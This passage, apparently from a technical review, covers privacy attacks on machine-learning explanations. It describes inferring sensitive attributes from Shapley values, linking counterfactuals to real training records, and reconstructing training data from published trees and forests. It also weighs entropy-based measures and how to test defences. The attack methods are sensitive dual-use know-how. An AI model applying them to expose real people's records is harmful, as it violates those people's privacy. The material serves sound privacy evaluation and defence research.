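In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (2022), Duddu and Boutet trained a classifier to infer a single attribute, such as race or sex, from the explanation. In one setting, the target model took the attribute as an input. In the other, they had removed it from both the training data and the inputs, so the explanation had no entry for it.

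Inference still worked in the second setting because other features are related to the attribute. Suppose half of the bank's applicants are women, a quarter work part-time, and 80% of the part-time workers are women. The form does not include sex, but the model gives part-time work a weight of −0.2. A part-time worker then gets a Shapley value of −0.2 × (1 − 0.25) = −0.15, and a full-time worker gets +0.05. An attacker who guesses "woman" for everyone with a value of −0.15 and "man" for everyone else is right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess without the report.

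An attacker who already knew which people worked part-time would also guess their sex correctly 65% of the time. The report reveals part-time work, and the attacker infers sex from it using only a general pattern in the population. The bank cannot prevent this inference by deleting the column for sex.

Duddu and Boutet tested four datasets and four types of model. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attack using only explanations beat one using only predictions. Adding the predictions to the explanations did not consistently improve the attack and sometimes made it worse. Extra data cannot reduce the available information, so the attack classifier was not making full use of its inputs. Comparing explanations with predictions does not show how much the attacker gained over someone who knows the applicant's job and household.

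### Who holds another person's report

All these attacks need another person's report or, for the stand-in maps, that person's prediction. The first thing to check is whether the report already includes the person's data. Luo and colleagues note that Google's demonstration and one academic tool show only the Shapley values, while IBM's demonstrations and the SHAP library also show the feature values. If a report prints an applicant's income next to its contribution, anyone with the report can read the income without an attack.

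If the report leaves the data out, the danger depends on what its holder already has.

| Who holds the report | Do they already have the applicant's data? | Can they query the same model? |
|---|---|---|
| the bank's loan staff | yes | yes |
| an outside firm that checks the model for bias | perhaps not | often, as part of the check |
| someone who sees it on social media | no | only as a customer |
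| a thief who copies stored reports | only if the thief took the applications too | only as a customer |

Loan staff learn nothing new from the attack. The outside firm is the most plausible attacker, since the bank may send it explanations to avoid sending personal data. A bank that does this should treat the explanations as personal data.

For the last two, the difficulty is learning how the model turns data into Shapley values, and the tests on commercial platforms do not show whether they could do this. Luo and colleagues queried models they had deployed themselves, whereas a bank's customers normally reach its model only through a loan application. A stranger who wanted 100 explanations might have to submit 100 applications, unless the bank offers an online eligibility check that anyone can use without proving who they are.

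The attacker may not need to send invented applicants, because users can pool their own records, as Luo and colleagues mention. If the model is linear, an attacker and one friend who know their own data and differ in every feature could each apply once and then decode any report that the model produces. More complicated models require more volunteers, which makes the attack harder to arrange.

The review by Oksuz and colleagues includes four reconstruction studies, none newer than 2024. Toma and Kikuchi repeated Luo and colleagues' first attack, but not the second, which needs no data. Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) warn that explanations can expose the people who query a model as well as those in its training data, and that defences against the known attacks are lacking.

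## Recovering training records from counterfactuals and released models

An explanation given to one person can expose someone else whose record is in the model's training data. This happens most directly when the service returns that record as the counterfactual.

### When the counterfactual is a real person

Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) introduced the explanation linkage attack in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*. The attacker uses fields such as age, gender and postcode, which remain after the data holder removes the names, to work out whose record the counterfactual comes from. These fields are called quasi-identifiers. Other people can often find them out, and a combination of them may fit only one person. Income and similar fields are private attributes.

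Goethals (2024) reprints the study in a doctoral thesis, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, with this example. Lisa is 21, single, lives in Brussels and earns $50,000. The model refuses her credit, and the service looks for the most similar person in its training data whom the model approves. It finds Fiona, who is 24, single, lives in Antwerp and earns $60,000. The service tells Lisa that she would have got the credit if she were three years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $10,000 more.

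Lisa applies these changes to her own details and gets Fiona's record. The advice does not mention relationship status, so Fiona must be single, like Lisa. The training data contain only one 24-year-old woman from Antwerp, so anyone who knows the names, ages, genders and cities of the people in the data can tell that the record is Fiona's. Lisa now knows Fiona's income and relationship status.

The attack assumes that Lisa knows who is in the training data. Thousands of 24-year-old women live in Antwerp, so a list of voters would not be enough. More precise fields would make the attack easier. Goethals cites an estimate that postcode, gender and full date of birth together identify 87% of US citizens.

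An attacker who can invent applicants could target a particular person. To expose Fiona, the attacker would submit an application for a 24-year-old woman in Antwerp and lower the income until the model refuses it and Fiona is the nearest approved record. If the service explains only refusals, people whom the model refuses never appear as counterfactuals. In Goethals's example, that protects five of the ten people in the training data.

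Goethals also counted how many people in public datasets have a unique combination of quasi-identifiers.

| Dataset | People | Fields treated as public | Unique | In a group smaller than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 48,842 | age, sex, race, relationship, marital status | 3.2% | 15.4% |
| Hospital patients | 8,160 | age group, race, gender, ethnicity, postcode | 6.3% | 37.1% |
| Heart disease | 303 | age, sex | 4.6% | 79.5% |
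| German credit | 1,000 | age and seven others, including job and housing | 83.7% | 100% |

The figures depend heavily on which fields the attacker can know. The German list includes how long a person has lived at their address, which a stranger may not be able to find out. Even 3.2% of Adult Income is about 1,550 people, although the attack exposes only those whose records the service returns. Goethals and colleagues propose making the quasi-identifiers less precise, so that several people match them.

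Besides being plausible, a real record is quick to find. Tools that return one include NICE in its standard setting and FACE.

### Synthetic counterfactuals

Other generators calculate a new point. In the loan model, the closest counterfactual for the refused applicant had income 0.41 and savings 0.62. These values come from the applicant's data and the decision boundary, so they need not match any past customer's. If they don't, a linkage attack can't use them to identify anyone.

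Some generators combine the applicant's own values with values from a training record. According to Babaei and colleagues, NICE can start from the nearest training record with the other decision and copy its values into the applicant's record until the decision changes. If copying Fiona's income is enough, Lisa's counterfactual is a 21-year-old in Brussels who earns $60,000. Lisa sees Fiona's income but cannot tell whose it is. If the model approves only after the service has copied Fiona's age, city and income, Lisa receives Fiona's whole record. An evaluator should therefore count how many of the generator's outputs exactly match a training record, even if its documentation calls them synthetic.

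Synthetic counterfactuals can also reveal who was in the training data. Babaei and colleagues' membership attack, which needs only a set of counterfactuals, combines six tests that other researchers designed for synthetic datasets. One test counts the counterfactuals within a fixed distance of a candidate's record, and a high count suggests membership. Another compares the density of counterfactuals around the candidate with the density of real people there, so that a common type of person is not mistaken for a member.

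According to *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023), an attacker who can request enough counterfactuals could use membership attacks to reconstruct the training data. This is much harder than testing whether one candidate record is in the data. Suppose that 100 of a million possible records are in the training data, and that a test correctly flags half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 50 true records and about 10,000 false ones. The attack is more realistic if the attacker already knows most of a person's record and needs to test only a few values for the missing field.

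The review by Oksuz and colleagues, which covers work up to August 2026, contains no study that reconstructs training records from counterfactuals. Its counterfactual studies copy models or infer membership, and its reconstruction studies all use attributions. Linkage is the only demonstrated way to get directly from a counterfactual to a training record, and it works only if the service returns real records or something close to them.

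### Reading a published tree

A company may publish a decision tree so that people can check its rules. Standard software stores the number of training records of each class in every leaf. Take the bank that approves only applicants with income above 0.7 and savings above 0.4, and suppose it trained its tree on six past customers:

| Leaf | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| income up to 0.7 | 0 | 3 |
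| income above 0.7, savings up to 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| income above 0.7, savings above 0.4 | 2 | 0 |

Anyone who reads the tree learns that both customers who repaid had income above 0.7 and savings above 0.4. A reader who knows that her neighbour was one of the six and repaid therefore learns this about her neighbour. She does not learn the exact amounts, or anything about the savings of the three customers in the first leaf. Many different sets of six customers fit the tree, and entropy can measure how much they differ.

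### Combining the trees of a forest

A random forest reveals more than a single tree because it contains many trees trained on the same people. Suppose two customers repaid their loans. One tree shows that exactly one of them owns a home, and another shows that exactly one has a job, but the two trees don't show whether the same customer has both. If a third tree has a leaf for homeowners with jobs containing one customer who repaid, the homeowner has the job and the other customer has neither.

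Ferry and colleagues automated this reasoning in 2024 with constraint programming, in which a general-purpose solver looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions. The unknowns are each person's attributes, their outcome, and the leaf they reach in each tree. The main conditions are:

- each person has exactly one outcome;
- the number of people with each outcome in each leaf equals the published count;
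- each person in a leaf satisfies every split on the path to it.

The attacker needs the full forest with its counts, the number of training records and the possible values of each attribute. Ferry and colleagues prove that reconstruction is NP-hard, but their solver usually found a solution.

Bootstrap sampling makes the attack harder. Many forests train each tree on a random sample of the N records, drawn with replacement. The probability that a record appears exactly b times in one tree's sample is

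p_b = C(N, b) × (1/N)ᵇ × (1 − 1/N)ᴺ⁻ᵇ

where C(N, b) is the number of ways to choose b of the N draws. With 100 records, a given record is absent from about 37% of trees, appears once in 37% and twice in 18%. The leaf counts therefore leave some people out and count others more than once, and many datasets fit them. The attack looks for the dataset that makes these repetitions most likely, by maximising the sum of log p_b over all records and trees.

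Ferry and colleagues trained random forests on 100-record samples of COMPAS, Adult Income and the credit card data, each reduced to between 15 and 22 yes-or-no attributes. Without bootstrap sampling, the attack recovered every attribute of every record from the deepest forests. With bootstrap sampling, it recovered about 90–95% of the data, regardless of the number of trees. Random guessing got 79% of attributes right on COMPAS, 75% on Adult Income and 74% on the credit card data.

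An error of 5–10% per attribute can leave most records with at least one wrong attribute. If the errors were independent, a 5% error over 15 attributes would leave 46% of records correct, and a 10% error over 22 attributes would leave 10%. The results also exclude runs in which the solver found no solution within five hours. With bootstrap sampling and 100 trees of unlimited depth, that happened in four of the five runs on the credit card data.

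Bootstrap sampling protects the training data by hiding which records each tree used. When Ferry and colleagues gave the attacker the best available estimate of how often each record had reached each leaf, the reconstruction error fell close to zero in large forests, even when they counted as wrong every attribute that the trees left undetermined.

The attack also worked on larger samples without bootstrap sampling. On COMPAS, it recovered 1,500 records without error in about two hours on average. The time grew roughly with the number of records to the power 1.7, so the full 7,206 records would take about 30 hours if the solver could hold a problem of that size. Poor accuracy did not protect the training data, as the attack recovered all the records from one set of COMPAS forests that was right on only 58% of new cases.

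A reconstructed row has no name, so the attacker needs quasi-identifiers to link it to a person. The attack is easier if she already knows those columns. Ferry and colleagues found that the more columns the attacker knew, the lower the error was on the rest. Knowing some people's complete records barely helped reconstruct other people's.

The risk also grows when a company releases several models trained on the same data, as Vidal and Ferry note in their 2026 survey.

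### Forests with noisy counts

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what is published. For a privacy budget ε, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is 2.7 for ε = 1 and 148 for ε = 5.

*Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) extends the attack to differentially private forests. These forests choose their splits at random, so the splits reveal nothing about the data, and they add random noise to the leaf counts. The trees share the privacy budget, so with ten trees and ε = 1, the noise in each count has an average size of about 10 records, while a tree with 32 leaves and 100 training records has only about three records per leaf. The attack adds the noise to the solver's unknowns and looks for the dataset that makes the published counts most likely.

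The table gives the average share of attributes it got wrong, for ten trees of depth 5.

| Privacy budget ε | Adult Income | COMPAS | Credit card customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Random guess | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

At ε = 5 the leak is clear, especially on COMPAS. At ε = 1 the attack beats random guessing by only two to six points, and guessing from how common each value is might do as well without the forest. The comparison also doesn't test the attack on people outside the training data, as Golob and colleagues did for synthetic data.

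At ε = 0.1 the attack did worse than guessing, probably because it fitted the noise. A different attack might still extract something from those counts.

Adding trees helps the attacker at first, but then hurts her because each tree gets a smaller share of the privacy budget. On COMPAS with ε = 1 and depth 5, the reconstruction error was 0.19 with one tree, 0.15 with five and 0.28 with 20. The paper concludes that a forest fully resists the attack only if it is no more accurate than a constant answer. But its detailed results include some forests, mostly with one tree or 30, that were more accurate than a constant answer and still gave the attacker no advantage.

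### What a copied tree reveals

Khouna and colleagues proved that an attacker can copy a tree exactly through counterfactual queries, but the copy shows only where the decision changes. If the bank's tree also split low-income customers by savings and refused both groups, no counterfactual would reveal that split. The copy also doesn't include the number of training customers in each leaf, so it looks the same whether the bank trained on six customers or six million. A service that also returns probabilities reveals a little more, but a leaf with a repayment probability of two thirds might still contain three customers or 30.

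The copy's boxes do not necessarily match the original leaves. For the bank that approves everyone with savings above 0.6, the copying attack split the square by income first and recorded the approved region as two boxes. An attacker who assumed that each box contained a past customer could be wrong about one of the boxes.

The thresholds do reveal something about individual records, because common training software puts a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training data. If the bank's software does this, an income threshold of 0.7 means that two past customers had incomes that average 0.7, such as 0.69 and 0.71 or 0.6 and 0.8.

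Ferry and colleagues leave open how well their attack would work without counts, when the attacker can assume only that each leaf contains at least one record of the class it predicts. The attack on private forests would also need changes to handle software that publishes only each leaf's majority label. The claim that an attacker could recover training records from a copied tree is therefore still an inference.

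## Uncertainty reduction as a measure of reconstruction

A published decision tree with customer counts in its leaves fits many training sets. A reader can work out which sets are possible but not which one is real. An evaluator can therefore measure how much uncertainty the tree leaves about the training set, because there is no single guess to check for error.

### The entropy of one cell

A cell is one person's value for one attribute. If its possible values have probabilities p₁ to pₘ, its Shannon entropy is

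H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. If all m values are equally likely, this is simply log₂ m, so a yes-or-no cell has 1 bit and a cell with four possible values has 2.

Suppose an attacker knows only that a customer's income falls into one of ten equally likely bands. The entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A published tree narrows the income to two of those bands, which leaves 1 bit. The remaining-uncertainty ratio is 1/3.32, so 30% of the uncertainty remains and the tree has removed 70%.

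The names that papers use for this ratio can be misleading. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* calls it the "uncertainty reduction" and, in its results, the "entropy reduction ratio", although a lower value means a better attack. A ratio of 0.95 in those results means that 95% of the uncertainty remains.

### Averaging over the cells of a table

Gambs, Gmati and Hurfin (2012), in *Reconstruction Attack through Classifier Analysis*, introduced the measure together with an attack on decision trees. The attacker builds a probabilistic dataset, a table in which each unknown cell holds a distribution over its possible values. She follows each branch of the tree to its leaf, narrows the attributes that the branch tests, and adds one row for each training record in the leaf. For n records with d attributes, the score is the average ratio over all cells:

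Dist = (1/(n × d)) × Σ (entropy of the cell after the attack / entropy of the cell before it)

A score of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the attacker learned nothing.

The 2023 paper has a small example with four records and three attributes, A, B and C. A can be any whole number from 10 to 15, B is 0 or 1, and C is 1, 2 or 3. The tree first splits off the records with C = 1, then splits the rest into those with A up to 11 and those with A of 12 or more.

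| True A, B, C | Possible A | Possible B | Possible C | Share of entropy left in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0, 3 | 12 to 15 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 0.774, 1, 0.631 |
| 14, 1, 2 | 12 to 15 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 0.774, 1, 0.631 |
| 11, 1, 2 | 10 or 11 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 0.387, 1, 0.631 |
| 14, 0, 1 | 10 to 15 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

For the third record, for example, the uncertainty about A falls from log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits before the attack to 1 bit after it, a ratio of 0.387. The twelve ratios add up to 8.83, so Dist is 0.736.

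The calculation leaves out the label, which the tree reveals completely. If the label records whether someone repaid a loan, it may be the most sensitive fact in the table. With the label as a fourth attribute, Dist would be 0.552. Gambs and colleagues count the label as an attribute, so an evaluator comparing two studies has to check which columns each included.

The experiments used 200 records from the Adult Income census data. Training the tree on more of those records brought the reconstruction closer to the real table. Another experiment simulated a company that releases a new tree after adding customers. The attacker reconstructs a table from each tree, pairs up the rows, and keeps only the values that both tables allow. Combining the tables improved the score by only 0.01 or 0.02.

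### Counting whole datasets

Averaging over cells loses information when the attacker knows something about a combination of cells. The 2023 paper shows this with a rule list, a model that tries its rules in order and uses the first that applies. Five records have three yes-or-no attributes, P, Q and R:

1. If P and Q are both yes, predict yes (2 training records).
2. Otherwise, if R is yes, predict no (2 training records).
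3. Otherwise, predict yes (1 training record).

In the first two records, P and Q are both yes and only R is unknown. In the other three, R is known, and P and Q cannot both be yes because the first rule would then have applied, but each could still be yes or no.

Counted cell by cell, P and Q are as uncertain as before in those three records. Eight of the 15 cells are still undetermined, so Dist is 8/15 = 0.533. But only three of the four combinations of P and Q are still possible, so together they have log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty per record instead of 2. The total is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.585 = 6.75 bits out of 15, or 0.450.

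A more careful average does not solve the problem. If the three combinations are equally likely, P is yes in only one of them, so P has 0.918 bits of uncertainty, and so does Q. The average is then 0.501, which is still above 0.450 because it ignores the dependence between P and Q.

*Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* therefore defines a joint measure, Dist_G, as the entropy of the complete tables that fit the model divided by the entropy of all tables that were possible before the model was known. In the four-record example, 36 different records are possible, so there are 36⁴ = 1,679,616 tables, or 20.68 bits. The tree leaves 16 × 16 × 8 × 12 = 24,576 of them, or 14.58 bits. Dist_G is 0.705, slightly lower than Dist.

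The two measures differ because they weight the attributes differently. Suppose a single record has one attribute with two possible values and another with three. An attacker who learns only the first attribute is left with three possible records, and one who learns only the second is left with two. Dist is 0.5 for both attackers, but Dist_G is 0.613 for the first and 0.387 for the second because it gives more weight to the attribute with more values.

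That weighting can also hide a serious leak. Suppose a record contains a person's HIV status and their income to the nearest pound, which has 100,000 possible values. HIV status has 1 bit of uncertainty and income has 16.6 bits. If an attack recovers only the HIV status, Dist_G is 0.94, while Dist is 0.5. An evaluator should therefore report the ratio for each sensitive attribute alongside either total.

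### Calculating the ratio for trees and rule lists

A table with a few hundred rows has far too many possible versions to list. For trees and rule lists, an evaluator only has to count the possible records at each leaf or rule. For a tree, the remaining entropy is

Σ Cⱼ × log₂(Nⱼ)

where Cⱼ is the number of training records in leaf j and Nⱼ is the number of different records that would reach the leaf. To get Nⱼ, one multiplies the number of values that each attribute can still take. The entropy before the attack is the number of records times the sum of log₂ of each attribute's number of values.

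The bank's tree in the previous section was trained on six customers. If we divide income and savings into ten bands each, every customer starts with log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits of uncertainty.

| Leaf | Customers | Possible records | Bits left per customer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income up to 0.7 | 3 | 7 × 10 = 70 | 6.13 | 0.92 |
| income above 0.7, savings up to 0.4 | 1 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 3.58 | 0.54 |
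| income above 0.7, savings above 0.4 | 2 | 3 × 6 = 18 | 4.17 | 0.63 |

The total is 30.3 of 39.9 bits, so Dist_G is 0.76.

For a rule list, Nⱼ is the number of records that satisfy rule j minus those that an earlier rule already caught. In the five-record example, four records have R equal to yes. One of them also has P and Q equal to yes, so the second rule caught only the other three. In longer lists, the earlier rules overlap with one another, so the calculation has to avoid subtracting a record twice. The amount of computation grows factorially with the number of rules.

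Because of these subtractions, a rule list reveals more about its data than a tree of the same size. A tree that makes the same decisions as the rule list can reveal even more, because it may need extra splits. The five-record rule list is equivalent to a tree with five leaves that tests P first. With that tree, only 3 of the 15 bits of uncertainty remain, a ratio of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for the rule list. So two models can give the same output for every input but reveal different amounts about the training records.

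The formulas depend on three assumptions:

- **Independent records.** What the attacker knows about one record must not depend on the others. This holds for one tree, where each record reaches one leaf. It fails for a forest, where the attacker has to reconcile several trees, which is why Ferry and colleagues used a solver.
- **Equal likelihood.** Every table that fits the model is equally likely.
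- **Exact counts.** If the company adds noise to the leaf counts, the true table may not be among the possible ones. The entropy of the remaining tables then no longer measures how close the attacker is to the truth.

### Optimal and greedy models

Most software builds a decision tree greedily, choosing the best next split without looking ahead. Other algorithms search for the most accurate tree of a given size. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* compares how much the two kinds of tree disclose about their training data.

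The experiments used the 7,214 COMPAS records and a tenth of the Adult Income records, because the optimal algorithm could not finish on the full Adult Income data. Converting all attributes to yes-or-no columns gave 24 columns for Adult Income and 27 for COMPAS. Trees and rule lists were trained with a maximum depth of 1 to 10 and a minimum of 1% to 5% of the records in each leaf or rule. The results are averages over five random splits of the data.

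Which kind leaked less depended on what they held fixed.

| Held fixed | Trees | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy on the training data | optimal leaks less | optimal leaks less |
| size of the model | optimal usually leaks more | optimal usually leaks more |
| the limits on depth and leaf size | optimal leaks less on Adult Income, more on COMPAS | optimal leaks more |

Greedy algorithms make unnecessary splits, and each one discloses something about the records that pass through it. An optimal model needs fewer splits to reach the same accuracy. For a company that needs a certain level of performance, the most useful comparison is at equal accuracy. But a company that switches algorithms without changing its depth limit may disclose more than before.

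These experiments do not test the advantage of the joint measure. Each rule tested a single attribute, so a record that fails a rule has a known value for that attribute, and no linked combinations arise as they did with P and Q. All the columns have two values, so every cell is either known or has its full 1 bit of uncertainty. Dist and Dist_G therefore both equal the share of cells whose values the model does not reveal. The equal-accuracy result thus means that optimal models test fewer different attributes per record.

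### Some records are more exposed than others

The ratio varies widely between people. For optimal rule lists with up to ten rules on Adult Income, the least exposed records had ratios above 0.95 and the most exposed had ratios below 0.60. A record that matches the first rule has one known column out of 24, so its ratio is 23/24, or 0.958. A record that passes through ten rules on different attributes has ten known columns, so its ratio is 14/24, or 0.583.

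The pattern was similar for all the models in the study. In a tree, the exposed people are those on long branches, such as the bank customer with high income and low savings. The tree leaves 54% of the uncertainty about her data, compared with 92% for the three customers in the first leaf. A model often needs a long branch to separate unusual people from the rest, so the exposure may fall mainly on small groups. The researchers leave open whether it does. An evaluator who has the training data can check by calculating the ratio for each record and comparing groups.

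### Where the ratio misleads

The formulas treat all values of an attribute as equally likely before the attack. If 95% of people have no criminal record and 5% have one, each person's value holds only 0.29 bits of uncertainty, not 1, because an attacker who guesses "none" is already right 95% of the time. Suppose a table has this attribute and one that divides people evenly, and an attack recovers only the criminal record. With equal likelihoods, half the uncertainty remains. With the true frequencies, 1 of 1.29 bits remains, or 78%. If the attack recovers only the evenly divided attribute, 22% remains instead of half. Assuming equal likelihoods can therefore overstate or understate an attack's success.

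Using true frequencies causes a different problem with rare conditions. If 1% of people have HIV, a person's HIV status has 0.08 bits of entropy. An explanation that raises one person's probability of having HIV to 50% increases the entropy to 1 bit. The ratio of remaining to initial entropy is then above 12, which wrongly suggests that the attacker knows less than before. For a rare sensitive fact, the change in probability is a better measure.

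Converting attributes to yes-or-no columns can hide a leak. If five marital statuses become five columns, the formulas give them 5 bits of uncertainty, although five possibilities amount to only 2.32 bits. If a branch shows that the "married" column is yes, the other four must be no and no uncertainty remains, but the formulas still treat those four as unknown and give a remaining uncertainty of 80%.

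The ratio depends on how many bands the evaluator divides a numeric attribute into. If an attack narrows income to a fifth of its range, ten bands become two and the ratio is 0.30. With 100 bands, 20 remain and the ratio is 0.65. The attack removes 2.32 bits in both cases, so the number of bits removed is easier to compare between studies. The 2023 paper suggests replacing the sum in the formula with an integral for continuous attributes, but this makes the ratio depend on the unit of measurement. If income is uniform on a scale from 0 to 1, the integral gives an initial entropy of zero, so the ratio is undefined.

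Entropy ignores how far apart the possible values are. An attack that narrows income to band 5 or 6 leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and so does one that narrows it to band 1 or 10. If each band covers £10,000, the best guess is wrong by £5,000 on average after the first attack and by £45,000 after the second. The distance-based error from the earlier section on reconstructed records captures this difference.

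An attacker may need only one good guess. Suppose one value has a probability of 50% and the other 50% is spread evenly over 1,024 values. The Shannon entropy is 6 bits, the same as for 64 equally likely values, but the attacker's first guess is right half the time instead of one time in 64. Min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the highest probability, is 1 bit for the uneven distribution and 6 bits for the even one. Hartley entropy, which depends only on the number of possible values, is about 10 bits and 6 bits. *On the Measurement of Privacy as an Attacker's Estimation Error* (2011) interprets min-entropy, Shannon entropy and Hartley entropy as worst-case, average-case and best-case measures of privacy. The three are equal when all values are equally likely, so the choice between them matters only if the evaluator uses realistic frequencies. According to the survey *Technical Privacy Metrics*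 (2015), many papers argue against entropy as a measure of privacy.

Dist_G compares the tables that fit the tree, whose rows are sorted by leaf, with the tables possible before the attack, whose rows can be in any order. Sorting reduces the number of possible tables without revealing anything about anyone.

As an extreme case, suppose a tree splits 1,000 customers by whether they own a home, and its leaves contain 600 owners and 400 others. Under Dist_G, the home-ownership column counts as perfectly reconstructed, a gain of 1,000 bits. But the attacker has learned only the number of owners, which is between 0 and 1,000 and so holds at most 10 bits. She does not know which customers own a home.

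In the four-record example, the tree removes 2.5 bits of uncertainty if the rows can come in any order. There are 12 ways to assign the four rows to leaves that hold two, one and one, so 294,912 of the 1,679,616 possible tables, or about 18%, fit the leaf sizes. Counting only one of these assignments gives 20.68 − 14.58 = 6.1 bits, which overstates the reduction.

A theorem in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports the lower figures. It bounds the mutual information between a tree on yes-or-no attributes and its training data, which is the average number of bits the tree reveals about the data. The bound grows in proportion to the number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of attributes, and does not depend on the number of training records. Publishing the counts adds at most log₂(n + 1) bits per count,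 where n is the number of records. A small tree therefore cannot reveal thousands of bits about its training data, even if it was trained on many people.

The higher figure applies to an attacker who can already tell which leaf a person reached, like the reader in the previous section who knows that her neighbour repaid. An evaluator should say which attacker the ratio applies to.

### What the ratio says about other attackers

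The 2023 paper describes its measure as a bound on any attacker with the same information, since she cannot tell the possible tables apart, whatever method she uses. The probabilistic dataset can also be used to infer membership. In the four-record example, no training record can have A = 14, C = 2 and a label of 1, because every record with that label and C above 1 has A of 11 or less. A record with A = 12, B = 0, C = 3 and a label of 0 could be either of two rows, with a 1 in 16 chance for each, so the probability that such a record is in the data is 12%.

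An attacker can reconstruct the data more accurately if she knows how common each value is in the population or how the training software works. If the software always chooses the split that best separates the labels, she can rule out every table in which a different split would have been better. If she knows that the model is optimal, she can rule out every table for which a better model exists.

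An attacker can learn more from the four-record tree by knowing that the software puts each threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training data. The threshold for A is 11.5, which is halfway between 11 and 12 and also between 10 and 13. So either the third record has A = 11 and the lower value in the first two records is 12, or the third has A = 10 and the lower value in the first two is 13. That leaves 12 combinations of A for these three records instead of 32. The threshold for C is 1.5, so at least one of the three must have C = 2. Together, these constraints reduce the remaining entropy from 14.58 to 12.98 bits and Dist_G from 0.705 to 0.63. A company that reported 0.705 as the most any attacker could learn would therefore understate what someone familiar with the software could learn.

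### Scoring an attribution or counterfactual report

No published study appears to have applied Dist or Dist_G to an explanation report about one person. In the closest work on attributions, Luo and colleagues estimated how many bits a Shapley value reveals about its feature. If a Shapley value reveals 2 bits about a feature with ten equally likely bands, 1.32 of the 3.32 bits of uncertainty remain, a ratio of 0.40. Their formula assumes that Shapley values are normally distributed, and they found no evidence against this when they tested it on the bank marketing and diabetes data.

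*Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) uses "SHAP entropy", which measures how evenly an explanation spreads over the features. The refused applicant's Shapley values of −0.2 and +0.06 have relative sizes of 77% and 23%, which gives a SHAP entropy of 0.78 bits. This does not measure how much an attacker still has to learn about the applicant's income. The attack in that paper, on a model that forecasts household energy use, treats low SHAP entropy as a sign that the record was in the training data.

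An evaluator could score an attribution report on a known model by counting the records that fit it. In the loan model, a refused applicant with savings of 0.20 has a Shapley value of −0.12 for savings. Dividing savings into ten equally likely bands gives an initial uncertainty of 3.32 bits. Knowing only the refusal reduces this to 3.18 bits, because the bank refuses people with low savings more often. The attacker without any data, who compares Shapley values with those of invented applicants, narrows savings to between 0 and 0.4. Together with the refusal, this leaves 1.99 bits, so the explanation gain, the reduction beyond what the refusal reveals, is 1.19 bits.

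The figure of 1.99 bits applies to only one attack on the report. An attacker who works out the weight and the average can calculate the savings of 0.20 exactly, leaving no uncertainty. For a tree, the evaluator can count every possible record, so the ratio applies to all attackers with the same information. For a neural network behind a service, the evaluator usually cannot do this, so the ratio measures only what the attempted attack achieved.

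A counterfactual report can be measured the same way. Suppose an attacker sees that the bank advised an applicant to reach income 0.5 and savings 0.5, and knows that the service minimises the Manhattan distance. For this model, the service changes only income, so the applicant's savings were 0.5 and their income was below 0.5. With ten bands for each attribute, five of the 100 possible records remain, which leaves 2.32 of the original 6.64 bits of uncertainty, or 0.35. The refusal alone would have removed just under 1 bit.

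*What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a calculation for counterfactuals, though it measures what the applicant learns about the bank's data. In its system, a refused applicant finds the most similar approved record in the bank's database without revealing their own data. The applicant also learns something about the distances to the approved records, and the paper calculates the mutual information between those records and the answers the applicant receives.

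The reported leak for the basic scheme on COMPAS is 1.514 in logarithms to base 2003, or 16.6 bits. To keep the calculation manageable, the test used only 100,000 equally likely sets of five records as possible databases, so 16.6 bits is also the most that any scheme could leak. The applicant therefore learns all five records, and the remaining-uncertainty ratio is 0. The two schemes meant to leak less also score 1.514 to three decimal places. The 717 different approved records in the data allow more than 180 trillion ordered sets of five, or about 47 bits, so a test with a realistic number of sets might show a difference between the schemes.

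The same conversion reveals a mistake in the paper's test on artificial data. The basic scheme leaks 3.13 to base 757, or 29.9 bits, but the five records can hold only 22.9 bits, so the stated base must be wrong. If all the schemes use the same base, the comparison between them still holds, and the best one leaks a quarter as much as the basic one. Papers that report a leak in bits should also give the entropy before the attack, so that readers can make this check.

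Attacks on attributions and counterfactuals can also assign a high probability to the wrong value, which the entropy of the attacker's distribution does not show. If an attack gives one income band a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is 0.79 bits whether or not the favoured band is correct. Under the original definition by Gambs and colleagues, the evaluator adds the true value to the attacker's set of possible values before calculating the entropy. An attacker who is certain of a wrong band then scores 0.30 instead of 0. This penalty is mild, since an attacker who correctly narrows income to two bands gets the same score.

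A stricter score is −log₂ of the probability that the attack gave to the true value, averaged over many people. In the example, the score is 0.15 bits if the favoured band is right and 6.49 bits if it is wrong, which is worse than the 3.32 bits for an attacker who knows nothing. The average equals the entropy if the attack's probabilities are accurate, so that its 90% guesses are right 90% of the time, and is higher if the attack is overconfident.

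## Testing whether a defence works

A test of a defence has to check whether an attacker can get around it and whether the explanations are still useful. If a company adds noise to its counterfactuals and the attacker's substitute model then agrees less often with the company's model, she may still restore the agreement by changing her method, and the noise may have made the advice useless to applicants.

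### The comparison to run

The evaluator first names what the defence should protect: the model's behaviour, a training record, or the record behind a report. She then runs the same attack with the same budget against a service that returns no explanations, one that returns ordinary explanations, and one that returns defended explanations. From the three scores she can calculate how much of the explanation gain the defence removes:

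gain removed = (undefended − defended) / (undefended − no explanations)

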